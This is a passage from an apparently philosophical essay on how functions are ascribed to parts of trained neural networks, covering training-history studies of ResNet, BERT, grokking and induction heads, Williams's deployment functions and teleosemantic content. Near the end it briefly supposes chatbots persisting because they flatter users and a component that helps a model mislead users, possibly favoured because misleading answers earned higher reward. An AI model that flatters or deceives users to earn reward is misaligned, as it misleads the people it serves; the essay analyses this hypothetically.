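Saphra (2023) makes a similar criticism of research on networks in *Interpretability Creationism*, a title that refers to explaining a model only by its final state and ignoring how it developed. She compares such explanations to the old European belief that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable to an honoured guest. Only the evolutionary history reveals that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird.

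In one of Saphra's examples, some language models have similar internal states for words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. This suggests that the models group words by grammar. But such words also tend to occur together, so a model could have learned that "football" often comes before "match" without learning anything about noun phrases. Saphra finds the grammatical reading more convincing for some models because they learn local relations first, and learn longer ones more easily when these can build on short, familiar phrases.

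She proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. She accepts that some claims don't require studying a model's history, such as that a certain neuron activates for a certain property. She also accepts that watching a model develop cannot replace experiments. Even ancient people, she writes, could see that eyes see, hearts pump blood and "brains are refrigerators". The last example, presumably a joke about Aristotle's belief that the brain cools the blood, shows that a purpose can seem obvious and still be wrong.

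A part without a current selected function could have any of several histories:

| Kind of structure | History | Example in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Came with something that lowered the loss, but did not lower it itself | Attention that a head has to put somewhere |
| Vestigial structure | Once lowered the loss and no longer does | Class-selective neurons in an image network |
| Reused structure | Formed because of one effect, then changed to have another | Induction heads that turn into function-vector heads (likely, but not established) |
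| Accident of initialisation | Was already there in the random starting weights | Features for single tokens in untrained language models |

A reused structure can acquire a new function, but someone who knows only its current role will be wrong about why it first formed.

The evidence for a vestigial structure is unusually good. In image classifiers, some neurons respond mainly to one class of picture, such as one breed of dog. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured this with an index that is, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator,

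selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average for the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.3 for the rest scores 0.5. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 90 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and fell over the next few, but did not disappear. In the finished network, removing the most selective of these neurons did less harm than removing neurons at random.

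Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty on selectivity in these layers to the training loss. The penalty lowered accuracy throughout training when it applied from the start, but made little difference when it began at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 5. They conclude that the selective neurons remain from a short period when the network needed them, perhaps as crude shortcuts, though nobody knows exactly how they helped. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first few epochs also did harm, so part of the damage may come from disturbing the network at a sensitive time.

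Whether such neurons still have a function depends on which period of selection counts. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's function depends on why selection has maintained it recently. By that standard, these neurons had a function in the first epoch and then lost it. On a theory that counts all past selection equally, they would still have the function but now fail to perform it.

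Biologists call the reuse of an old structure for a new function *exaptation*. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a possible case among function-vector heads, which encode a prompt's task. Earlier in training, many of the strongest of these heads scored about as high on induction as specialised induction heads do. Their induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose. The heads that ended as induction heads never had high function-vector scores, so the change went only one way. This sequence does not show that a head became good at the later job because it had done the earlier one.

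Accidents of initialisation can mislead a researcher who never looks at an untrained network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite studies in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights, as did saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the output. Because these networks had not been trained, some of the structure that these methods find must come from the input data or from the method itself.

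### Attention that follows syntax

BERT, a language model from 2018, learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads follow grammar. One might attend from a noun to its adjective, and another from an object to its verb. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this *syntactic attention structure*. In 2019, Clark and colleagues had observed it in fully trained models, and Voita and colleagues had found that removing these specialised heads did more harm than removing others. These findings naturally suggested that the heads were for handling grammar.

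Across 25 BERT models trained from different random starts, those whose attention followed syntax more closely were not noticeably better at predicting words or judging grammar. Saphra, who worked on the study, describes this comparison in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*.

Chen and colleagues retrained the standard 12-layer BERT from three random starts and took two measurements during training. An attachment score measured how often the heads' attention picked out the word that each word is grammatically attached to. BLiMP tested knowledge of grammar using pairs of similar sentences, only one of which is acceptable, so a model that guesses gets half of them right.

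In every run, the loss fell steeply from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. The attachment score shot up as this fall began. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP suddenly began to improve.

To find out whether the grammar depended on the attention, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where L_words is the usual loss for the hidden words, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention to grammatical partners, and a negative λ rewards it. The averages over three random starts after 100,000 steps were as follows. (GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which each model received some further training.)

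| Syntactic attention during training | Word-prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the penalty on throughout, neither the attachment score nor accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply. If syntactic attention were only a side effect, suppressing it should not have affected grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities. This seems too strong for grammar as a whole, because an accuracy of 0.67 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty may also have removed more than they intended, because it discouraged attention to a word's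 closest grammatical partners for any purpose. The model may therefore have suffered from losing information as well as from losing specialised heads.

Rewarding syntactic attention improved the model early on but made it much worse in the end, with no better grammar. Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between strategies. When they penalized syntactic attention, the loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, well before the usual fall, which they take as a sign of another useful strategy that syntactic attention normally suppresses. Penalizing the attention briefly seems to let the model benefit from both. However, the gain was small even with the best of the several durations they tried, 3,000 steps, and was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the penalty midway through the change at step 6,000 produced the worst models, and after longer suppression the usual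 jump in syntactic attention never occurred.

Evidence from finished models could therefore have misled researchers in either direction. The comparison of 25 models suggested that syntactic attention did not matter, but Saphra thinks the models may have differed too little in syntactic attention to show its effect.

Removing a head from a finished model can overstate its importance. If a later component has learned to cancel an obsolete head's output by a fixed amount, removing only the head leaves the cancelling in place. The model then gets worse, and the head appears essential. Ablation can also miss a part that mattered only for learning, as it did with the selective neurons in ResNet-50.

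### Parts and abilities that fade

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes a network that replaced one solution with another during training. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on others. Much later, its accuracy on unseen sums suddenly rose to nearly perfect, a phenomenon called *grokking*.

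By then the network had learned a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a few whole numbers k, it represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It can then combine two numbers with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and favour the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest. If c is the right remainder, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, the angle is a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1 for every k. A wrong answer gives a smaller value.

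Nanda and colleagues could measure this general method separately because they knew which frequencies, or values of k, it used. They removed all other frequencies to see how well the method worked alone, and removed the key frequencies to see how well the network did without it. The general method grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy rose suddenly later, in a clean-up phase when weight decay removed the memorising components. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that, until then, noise from the memorised solution had drowned out the general one.

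The memorising weights had lowered the training loss, so training did select them. Once the general method gave the right answers to the same sums, memorising them made little further difference to the loss, and weight decay pulled the weights towards zero. Barez and colleagues describe this as a competition between circuits that differ in efficiency under weight decay. The idea is that memorising takes more weight for every extra sum, while the general method needs about the same weight however many sums there are. If so, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when it trains further on a small enough set of sums, and a set of intermediate size should produce only partial generalisation. These predictions make the explanation testable, unlike an adaptationist story that can explain anything, and experiments by Varma and colleagues in 2023 confirmed both.

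A network can also lose a whole ability during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data. The networks could either work out the answer from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or recall an answer stored in their weights. In-context learning appeared first, then disappeared as the networks came to rely on their weights. This happened in networks of various sizes and on several datasets. The training loss kept falling throughout, so watching the loss alone would have given no reason to suspect the change.

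*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a later study of how in-context learning can fade during training, found that the ability persisted when the data were changed so that the item the network had to label exactly matched one of the examples in the prompt. This suggests that the ability had faded because another strategy eventually did better on the original data.

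*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia language models to see how common such changes are. It used a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of every checkpoint with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

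Some features existed in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000, as one would expect if induction relies on information about previous tokens. Features that a language model rated as more complex also tended to peak later, although the correlation was moderate (0.31).

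Once formed, most features lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Eleven of Pythia's 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so even a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would last for only 66 per cent of them. Fading therefore seems uncommon among features that form during training. But a feature's contribution can change while the feature persists. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun, different features contributed most at different stages. Ge and colleagues studied only Pythia models and fairly simple tasks.

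### Experiments on the training process

Researchers can use several kinds of evidence from training to distinguish a function from a side effect.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the part during training | Whether later abilities depend on it | Whether training kept it for that reason, and whether the suppression removed something else too | A new training run for each strength and timing |
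| Change the objective so that the supposed effect no longer helps | Whether the part forms because of that effect | Which of the other changes in the objective mattered | A new run, plus controls |
| Vary the random start | Whether the part is an accident of one run | What would happen without it, if every run has it | Many runs, unless someone has published a set |
| Follow the order of events | That a part cannot have produced an ability that came before it | Whether the earlier event caused the later one or both had another cause | Little, if checkpoints exist, but their spacing limits the detail |

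Changing the training objective gives the most direct evidence about selected effects. Saphra draws a parallel with the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird that lays patterned eggs. Charles Swynnerton suggested that the patterns help the birds recognise their own eggs among those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in their nests. Nineteenth-century naturalists had thought the patterns were camouflage. Part of the evidence for Swynnerton's idea is that nesting birds with patterned eggs gradually lose the patterns after spreading to islands without such parasites.

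Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, studied induction heads by training language models with a billion weights and leaving some tokens out of the loss. Whenever a pair of tokens was repeated in a text, they excluded the second token of the repeated pair. For example, if "A B" had already occurred, the loss did not include the prediction of B after a later A. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens.

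In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point put more than 80 per cent of their attention on the token that an induction head should find. Only one head did so in the altered model, which was also 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. To check whether learning from fewer tokens explained this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens left out at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model copied with 93.7 per cent accuracy, the model with random gaps with 93.5 per cent, and the altered model with 13.3 per cent. This is good evidence that heads normally learn to copy because copying lowers the loss.

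The altered objective removed the reward for copying, but it also rewarded the model for avoiding copying. After a second A, the next token counted toward the loss only if it had *not* followed A before. The model could therefore lower its loss by making B, the token that followed the first A, less likely. Of the ten heads in the altered model whose attention looked most like induction, six lowered the score of the token an induction head would copy, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. These heads may be by-products, but the altered objective also gave them a possible new use, suppressing repetition, and training may have selected them for it.

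Some of the remaining pattern seems to have come from initialisation. Şahin and colleagues took the activations of a trained model's early layers, which carry information about previous tokens, and inserted them into an untrained model. The highest induction score among the untrained model's later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that stood out were also among the strongest at the end of ordinary training, so a random tendency may help determine which heads later learn to copy.

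The same experiment tests a broader claim about what induction heads are for. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads drive many kinds of in-context learning, because both improve at about the same time. Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. The altered model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary one 20.6. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, the altered model did better, by 22.1 per cent to 15.1. Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model, so they do not need to be strong induction heads first, even if many normally are.

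Each main model trained on 41.7 billion tokens. Because these comparisons take so much compute, Şahin and colleagues trained the model with random gaps for only the first 5,000 of 19,900 steps. Most of their results come from one random start, though two extra runs on different hardware showed similar trends.

Varying the random start also affects how specifically researchers should describe a part. Biderman and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that circuits keep the same general mechanism across checkpoints and model sizes, though their particular components change a good deal. Biderman and colleagues infer that a claim about a particular neuron may describe an accident of one model, and that a theory should describe whatever stays the same.

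### Whether the present role is enough

Biderman and colleagues want much more of this research. They compare engineers today to film-makers who leave mistakes for the editors to fix. When a model behaves badly, engineers train it a little more or filter its output, and seldom ask why training produced the behaviour. A science of training would let them predict a model's properties before a run finishes, intervene when training goes wrong and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. So far, engineers can predict the overall loss reliably, but particular abilities much less well.

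One of their models for good theory is itself adaptationist reasoning. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth over four decades later. Gould and Lewontin's criticism applies much less to claims about purpose that, like Darwin's, make predictions that could prove wrong.

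Engineers can reply that to predict what a network will do, or to repair it, they need to know what its parts do now, not how they arose. If removing a component stops a harmful output, it makes no difference whether the component is an adaptation, a vestige or an accident. A network's history also doesn't affect further training by the simplest form of gradient descent, which computes each step from the current weights and the training data. Two networks with identical weights would change identically if trained on the same data.

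All of this is true if the engineers have already described the present role correctly. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* gives an example of how they might not have. A scientist who has never seen a light bulb notices that it gives off heat. To explain how, she builds a radiator, which heats just as well and, like the bulb, warms up when connected to electricity. But the radiator is a poor model of how the bulb produces heat, because the bulb does so through a mechanism designed to produce light. Her model gives her no reason to expect a thin wire inside a glass container.

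Elber-Dorozko criticizes a method in neuroscience in which researchers train a network on a task, find that its activity correlates with brain activity, and conclude that the brain performs the task in a similar way. She objects that the brain may perform the task only as a side effect of abilities that evolved or developed for other reasons, as it presumably does with chess. She allows that systems with different histories may work similarly, but she treats history as evidence about the present mechanism that correlations alone cannot replace.

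A defender of causal roles can accept this, because the scientist could also have found the wire by opening the bulb. Repair is harder for the defender to explain. As an incandescent bulb ages, metal from the wire can blacken the glass, so the bulb still gives off plenty of heat but much less light. If the bulb is a heater, it needs no repair. A complete account of how the bulb now works would explain both the heat and the dimness without making either a fault, whereas the dimness is a fault because people made the bulb to give light.

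## Functions that come from designers and users

Philosophers call a light bulb's function of giving light an *artifact function*. An object has this kind of function because somebody intends it for a purpose, and that intention sets the standard for whether the object succeeds or fails. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a thermostat whose display reads 70.3 °F. The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers meant the display to be true, so a reading of 50 °F in the same room would be a mistake.

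Makers and users can intend different things. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses laws as artifacts, uses the legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg's distinction between *design function* and *use function*. A screwdriver's design function is to turn screws, but a painter who keeps one for opening tins gives it a different use function. Even writers who more or less equate an object's proper function with its design function accept that a later use can eventually become its proper function. An old church that a town has run as a library for a hundred years is a plausible example.

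Artifact functions are fairly easy to find for a whole AI system. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, points out that people build or operate software for a specific purpose, so others can understand it by its design and goals even when its workings are hidden. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose explaining an algorithm by its goals, the domain it applies to and how far it achieves those goals. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the function designers intended for a large language model is to produce true sentences relevant to a query. They may have intended more than this, since companies also want products that people enjoy using. Any of these aims would give a standard for judging the whole system, but none specifies what a component such as an attention head should do.

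### Parts that nobody designed

The parts of an ordinary artifact usually get their functions the same way the whole does. A light bulb has a filament, for example, because someone put it there to glow. Engineers who build a neural network choose the number of layers and heads, the activation function and the loss. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), the architecture defines a *hypothesis class*, the set of all networks with that structure but different weights, and training selects one of them.

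*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) stresses that this procedure is not mysterious. Students in a first machine-learning course often write their own backpropagation, the method that calculates the gradient. The trained network is the opaque part. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) claims that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network carries out, because the algorithm developed during training. That now looks too strong, since Wang and colleagues recovered much of one such algorithm, though they had to find it by experiment, as physiologists did with the function of the heart.

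In *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that such systems are a problem for theories that base functions on design. The abstract, which appears on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, is about whole models. Its conclusion is that nobody can ascribe functions to opaque machine-learning models on the leading design-based theory, the *ICE theory* of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. The letters stand for intentional, causal-role and evolutionary. Roughly, the theory allows someone to ascribe the function of doing F to an object only if

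- they believe that the object can do F when people use it according to a certain plan, and that this helps the plan to succeed;
- they can justify these beliefs; and
- the people who developed the plan selected the object for doing F and passed the plan on to users.

According to the philosopher Iwan Williams, Hurshman argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions that derive from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what happens at that level. Williams reports this argument in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology.

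GPT-2 small shows why this is plausible. Its engineers chose to give it 144 attention heads. But until Wang and colleagues published their work, more than three years after the model's release, nobody had any reason to think that head 9 in layer 9 moved names, so nobody could have selected it for doing so. People can now justifiably believe that the head moves names, but this doesn't change how it came to be there. An engineer who trimmed the model and deliberately kept this head because it moves names would come much closer to meeting the ICE conditions.

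Even if Hurshman is right about the ICE theory, opaque models might still have functions, because the theory could be wrong. Hurshman had proposed a different theory in 2023, on which an artifact's functions are the effects that help its *kind* persist. If people keep building chatbots because chatbots answer questions, then answering questions would be a function of chatbots, whatever their engineers believed about how they work. But if chatbots also persisted because they flatter people, flattery would be a function too, even if their engineers never wanted it.

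### A transformer compiled from a program

Some transformers have parts that somebody intended. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. One of their programs calculates, at each position in a string, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "x a x x", the fractions are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

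The compiled network does this in two steps. An MLP writes 1 at every position that holds an x and 0 everywhere else. An attention head then attends equally to all positions up to the current one and averages these numbers. At the fourth position, each attention weight is 1/4, so the head computes (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3/4.

Suppose a bug in the compiler made the head attend only to the latest two positions. It would then output 1 at the fourth position instead of the 3/4 that the program specifies. The head would be defective by the programmer's standard even if no working version had ever existed, because that standard doesn't depend on a history of selection.

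Suppose gradient descent happened to arrive at the same weights as the correctly compiled network. If a part can have a function only when somebody had beliefs about that part, then the head in the compiled network has the function of averaging, but the identical head in the trained network has no function. This is odd if people use both networks for the same job and would mind equally if either head stopped working.

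### Functions that nobody needs to know about

Williams agrees that intentions give AI systems their functions but denies that anyone must have intentions about the parts. The account has two steps:

1. A system has the *deployment function* of doing G if agents design, deploy or use it to do G.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function G by doing F.

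A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its engineers trained it only to predict the next token. If one of its heads contributes by finding the country a question is about, finding the country is that head's function. The head in the compiled transformer and its trained twin would both have the function of averaging if people used the two networks to calculate the same thing.

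The step from system to component closely resembles Cummins's definition of a causal-role function. However, on Cummins's definition an investigator can choose any capacity they want to explain, whereas deployment functions depend only on capacities that people want the system to have.

Williams supports the account with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming these structures, because this is how they contributed to the durability the Romans wanted. A 2017 study by Jackson and colleagues, which Williams cites, attributes the minerals to reactions between water and rock inside the concrete. The example resembles a trained network in that the builders chose the ingredients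 but did not put the plates there themselves.

However, the example does not clearly favour deployment functions over selected effects. Roman builders may have kept using the recipe because harbours made with it lasted. In that case, selection kept the recipe partly because of what the minerals did, even though nobody knew about them. The first harbour wall built this way would be a better test. Its minerals had no such history, yet they contributed to what the builders wanted. If they already had a function, it came from the builders' aim.

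### Three requirements

Williams sets three requirements for an account of the functions that give internal states their content. The functions should provide a standard of failure, allow for misrepresentation, and be relevant to what interpretability researchers are trying to explain.

A deployed system can be judged to have failed because people intend it to behave in a certain way. For Williams, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution" to this behaviour, whereas on a causal-role account such as Cummins's, it merely has a different role. The word "characteristic" is important because, under the definition, a component has a function if it contributes to the system's purpose, and a broken component may contribute nothing. Taken literally, the definition would mean that a component lost its function when it broke, which is the usual objection to Cummins.

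Something therefore has to determine which contribution is characteristic of a part. Rubner's standard, typical behaviour, is often enough. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model and a memory fault corrupts a head in one of them, the other 999 show what the head should be doing. A model that exists in one copy and has never worked is a harder case. It fails by its makers' standard, but there may be no fact about which head is at fault, because several different changes could each have made the model work. This problem doesn't arise for the compiled network, because its program specifies what each part should do.

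Misrepresentation is a special case of failure. Suppose a component of a bank's chatbot has the deployment function of carrying information about whether a customer's payment is late. If the component signals "late" for a customer who has paid, it misrepresents that customer, at least on theories that derive what a state represents from its function. If the signal merely correlated with late payment, this case would be an exception to the correlation rather than an error.

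According to Williams, functions that come from a system's causal history can also meet these two requirements. Williams prefers deployment functions for their explanatory relevance. Interpretability researchers want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. Williams argues that this mostly requires understanding how a model's parts affect its performance on the tasks people use it for now, and that training may have favoured different roles for those parts.

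### A misconception about bats

The accounts disagree most clearly when a model's training and its use call for different outputs. Suppose engineers train a language model only to predict text, and a company then deploys it to answer factual questions. In the training text, "Bats are" continues with "blind" 70 per cent of the time and "able to see" 30 per cent (these numbers are invented). Bats can see, so the more common continuation is a misconception.

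One component raises the logit of "blind". With the component in place, the model gives "blind" a probability of 0.7 and "able" a probability of 0.3. Without it, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The average loss on this token is

with the component: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

without the component: −0.7 ln 0.2 − 0.3 ln 0.8 = 1.19

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, so the model could not predict the text better here. But if the chatbot samples its words from these probabilities, it gives the false answer 70 per cent of the time with the component and 20 per cent of the time without it.

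The deployment account has different implications depending on what else the component does. The component might affect only sentences about bats, or it might retrieve facts about many animals and get most of them right, because what people write about most animals is true. The table lists these two cases separately.

| Account | Function of the component | When it raises "blind" | When damage stops it from raising "blind" |
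|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | Raising "blind", in an analysis of how the model predicts text | It plays its role | It loses the role, but this is not a malfunction |
| Selected-effects | Raising "blind" where the training text tends to have it | It works properly | It malfunctions |
| Deployment, if it affects only bats | None | The chatbot fails, but the component does not malfunction | Nothing malfunctions, and the chatbot improves |
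| Deployment, if it retrieves facts about animals | Supplying true facts about animals | It malfunctions | The fault is gone, if it still retrieves the other facts |

On Williams's definition, a component gets a function only by contributing to the system's purpose. A component that does nothing except spread a misconception about bats makes no such contribution, so it has no function to fail at. The deployment account therefore doesn't have to count a component as faulty whenever it causes a false answer, just as a stone in a shoe makes the shoe worse without being a defective part of it.

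Disagreement is sharpest over damage. A defender of selected effects has to say that the component malfunctions when it stops making the word "blind" more likely, even though the company's customers now get better answers. This seems wrong only if "malfunction" implies that somebody should fix the part. A mosquito whose mouthparts cannot pierce skin has a malfunctioning organ, even though the people it would have bitten are better off.

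The selected-effects account also has some explanatory relevance here. A researcher who wants to predict the chatbot's other false answers can look at what people often get wrong in the text it learned from. Saying that the chatbot is supposed to answer truthfully identifies the error but does not explain it. The explanation that training favoured whatever people usually write suggests that similar errors will occur wherever a misconception is common, and that errors about obscure facts will probably have a different cause. Williams thinks interpretability researchers want predictions like these, among other things.

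Companies usually train a model further before they deploy it as a chatbot. If this training rewarded true answers, it would lower the probability of "blind", and a component that raised it would survive despite that effect. On a theory that counts only recent selection, raising "blind" might then no longer be the component's function. The more closely the training objective matches the intended use, the less the selected-effects and deployment accounts differ.

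### Conflicting, changing and missing uses

A novelist might use the company's chatbot to write dialogue for a character who believes that bats are blind. Because Williams's definition includes whatever agents design, deploy *or* use a system to do, the chatbot now has two functions. The component that makes "blind" more likely hinders the company's function but contributes to the novelist's, so it gets a function from the novelist that it could not get from the company.

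A defender could accept this and always name the purpose, saying that the component does its job for the novelist and is a nuisance to the company. People already talk this way about tools, as when they say a knife is blunt enough for a child's lunchbox but too blunt for a cook. The defender could instead give the company's stated goal priority within the domain it names, in line with Loi and colleagues' proposal for explaining algorithms. A user who asks for something else would then have no grounds for calling the system faulty.

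Some conflicts are less of a problem than they seem. Suppose a fraudster wants the chatbot to write fake invoices, and a component makes it refuse. The component has never contributed to writing fake invoices, so under the definition it has no function relative to the fraudster's aim and cannot malfunction by that standard.

Research use is harder for this account to handle. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 small to complete sentences about Mary and John. If this counts as using the system *to* find indirect objects, investigators can create deployment functions by choosing a task to study, and the account loses much of its advantage over Cummins's. Otherwise, some other use has to give the name movers their function. People have also used GPT-2 to write ordinary text, which requires getting names right, so that use could supply the function. This explanation works for models used outside the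 laboratory, but not for the small transformers that Singh and colleagues trained only to study them.

Deployment functions can also change while the weights stay the same. Suppose the company runs its model on Monday as a typing aid, which suggests what people are likely to write next, and on Tuesday as a reference service. Every experiment on the weights would give the same result on both days. But the component that makes "blind" more likely has the function of suggesting a common phrase on Monday, and on Tuesday it either has no function or fails to perform a different one.

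The functions of other artifacts change in the same way. Doctors gave people aspirin for pain long before they began prescribing small doses to prevent blood clots. Its effect on clotting, once a side effect, became the reason for taking the pill, though the chemical stayed the same. Williams could add that interpretability researchers take their criteria of success from current use, so they need functions that follow that use.

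A function that can change overnight when a company adopts a new purpose explains less about the network. The model's outputs depend on its weights and on what people type, and the new purpose affects neither. The new purpose also can't explain why the component is there. Cummins gave up that kind of explanation too, but defenders of selected effects regard it as a large part of what functional claims are for.

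On Shea's theory, a network whose weights match a trained model's by chance may never acquire a function. On Williams's account, it gets one as soon as somebody uses it to answer questions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* is stricter and denies that an accidental duplicate of a language model would provide truths at all, because nobody designed it and it did not learn from anything people wrote on purpose. In Ehrenberg's terms, someone who found this network and began to consult it would give it a use function, but it would still have no design function.

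Many parts of a large model may have no current use. For example, the model behind a bank's English-language chatbot might contain attention heads that handle Icelandic grammar. Training selected these heads for something, but on the deployment account they have no function at the bank. They would acquire one if the bank started using the chatbot to serve customers in Icelandic.

Harmful abilities that nobody wanted matter more to researchers than idle ones. If a component helps a model mislead its users, but nobody designs, deploys or uses the model for that purpose, then misleading people is not the component's deployment function. Researchers would still want to find the component and describe how it works, which requires knowing its causal role. Under the deployment account, the system is failing when it misleads people, but this doesn't show whether the component is a damaged part that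 once helped the model answer honestly or an intact part that training favoured because misleading answers earned a higher reward. Engineers would want to know, because restoring a damaged part might solve the problem, whereas an intact part could return if they removed it and then trained the model on the same reward.

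## What internal states are about, and whether training settles it

If a component of a bank's chatbot signals "late" for a customer who has paid, the signal can be mistaken only if it is about that customer's payment. A state's *content* is what the state is about. According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. If one of these theories is right, a dispute over a component's function is also a dispute over the content of its signals.

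### Flies and pellets

The theories need functions because information alone leaves no room for error. Frogs snap at passing flies, but they also snap at small dark pellets that an experimenter flicks past them, and the same state of the frog's visual system sets off both snaps. The usual measure of the information that a state R carries about a feature z is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z, in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows whether R has occurred. Suppose that in 1,000 moments a frog sees 100 flies and 10 pellets, and the state occurs in exactly those 110 moments (invented numbers). The state then carries about 0.42 bits of information about flies and 0.50 bits about small dark moving things. A theory that picked whichever content the state carries most information about would pick "small dark moving thing", and the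 frog would never be wrong about a pellet.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a general difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, the correlations give no reason to say that the state means "dog" and is wrong rather than that it means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is right. Proponents of teleosemantic theories reply that only some of the correlations explain why the system has the state. If the system has the state because of its correlation with dogs, the state is supposed to occur with dogs, and it misrepresents when a horse triggers it.

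It is less clear whether the frog's state is supposed to occur with flies. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Shea in saying it is. Frogs kept the habit of snapping at small dark things because those things were usually flies, or at least food. Snapping at things that were not food did nothing to keep the habit going, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed.

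Neander argued instead that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is responding to these properties, as it evolved to do, and physiologists cite them when they explain how frogs catch prey. On this view the state is accurate about the pellet, and the frog goes hungry because someone has replaced the flies with pellets. The state could still misrepresent, for example if damaged nerve cells produced it in response to a large, pale object.

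Fodor thought that history could not settle whether a frog's internal state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things, since the flies that fed the frog's ancestors were also small, dark and moving. Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* is not much help here. In his example of a toy that sorts balls by size, the balls' colour made no difference to how they fell. But both kinds of property mattered to the frog's survival, because darkness and movement triggered its snap and the flies' food value kept it alive.

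Neander holds that what a state is about depends on what the mechanism that produces it can respond to, while Shea, like Millikan before him, holds that it depends on what must be present for the behaviour that uses the state to succeed. The choice between these views matters a great deal for language models, because the mechanisms that produce their states can respond only to text.

### The next-token argument

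Someone who doubts that language models represent anything except text can argue as follows:

1. A state represents what it has the function of indicating.
2. A state has whatever function training selected it for.
3. *Pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a body of text, selects only for predicting the next token.
4. So the model's internal states are about tokens.

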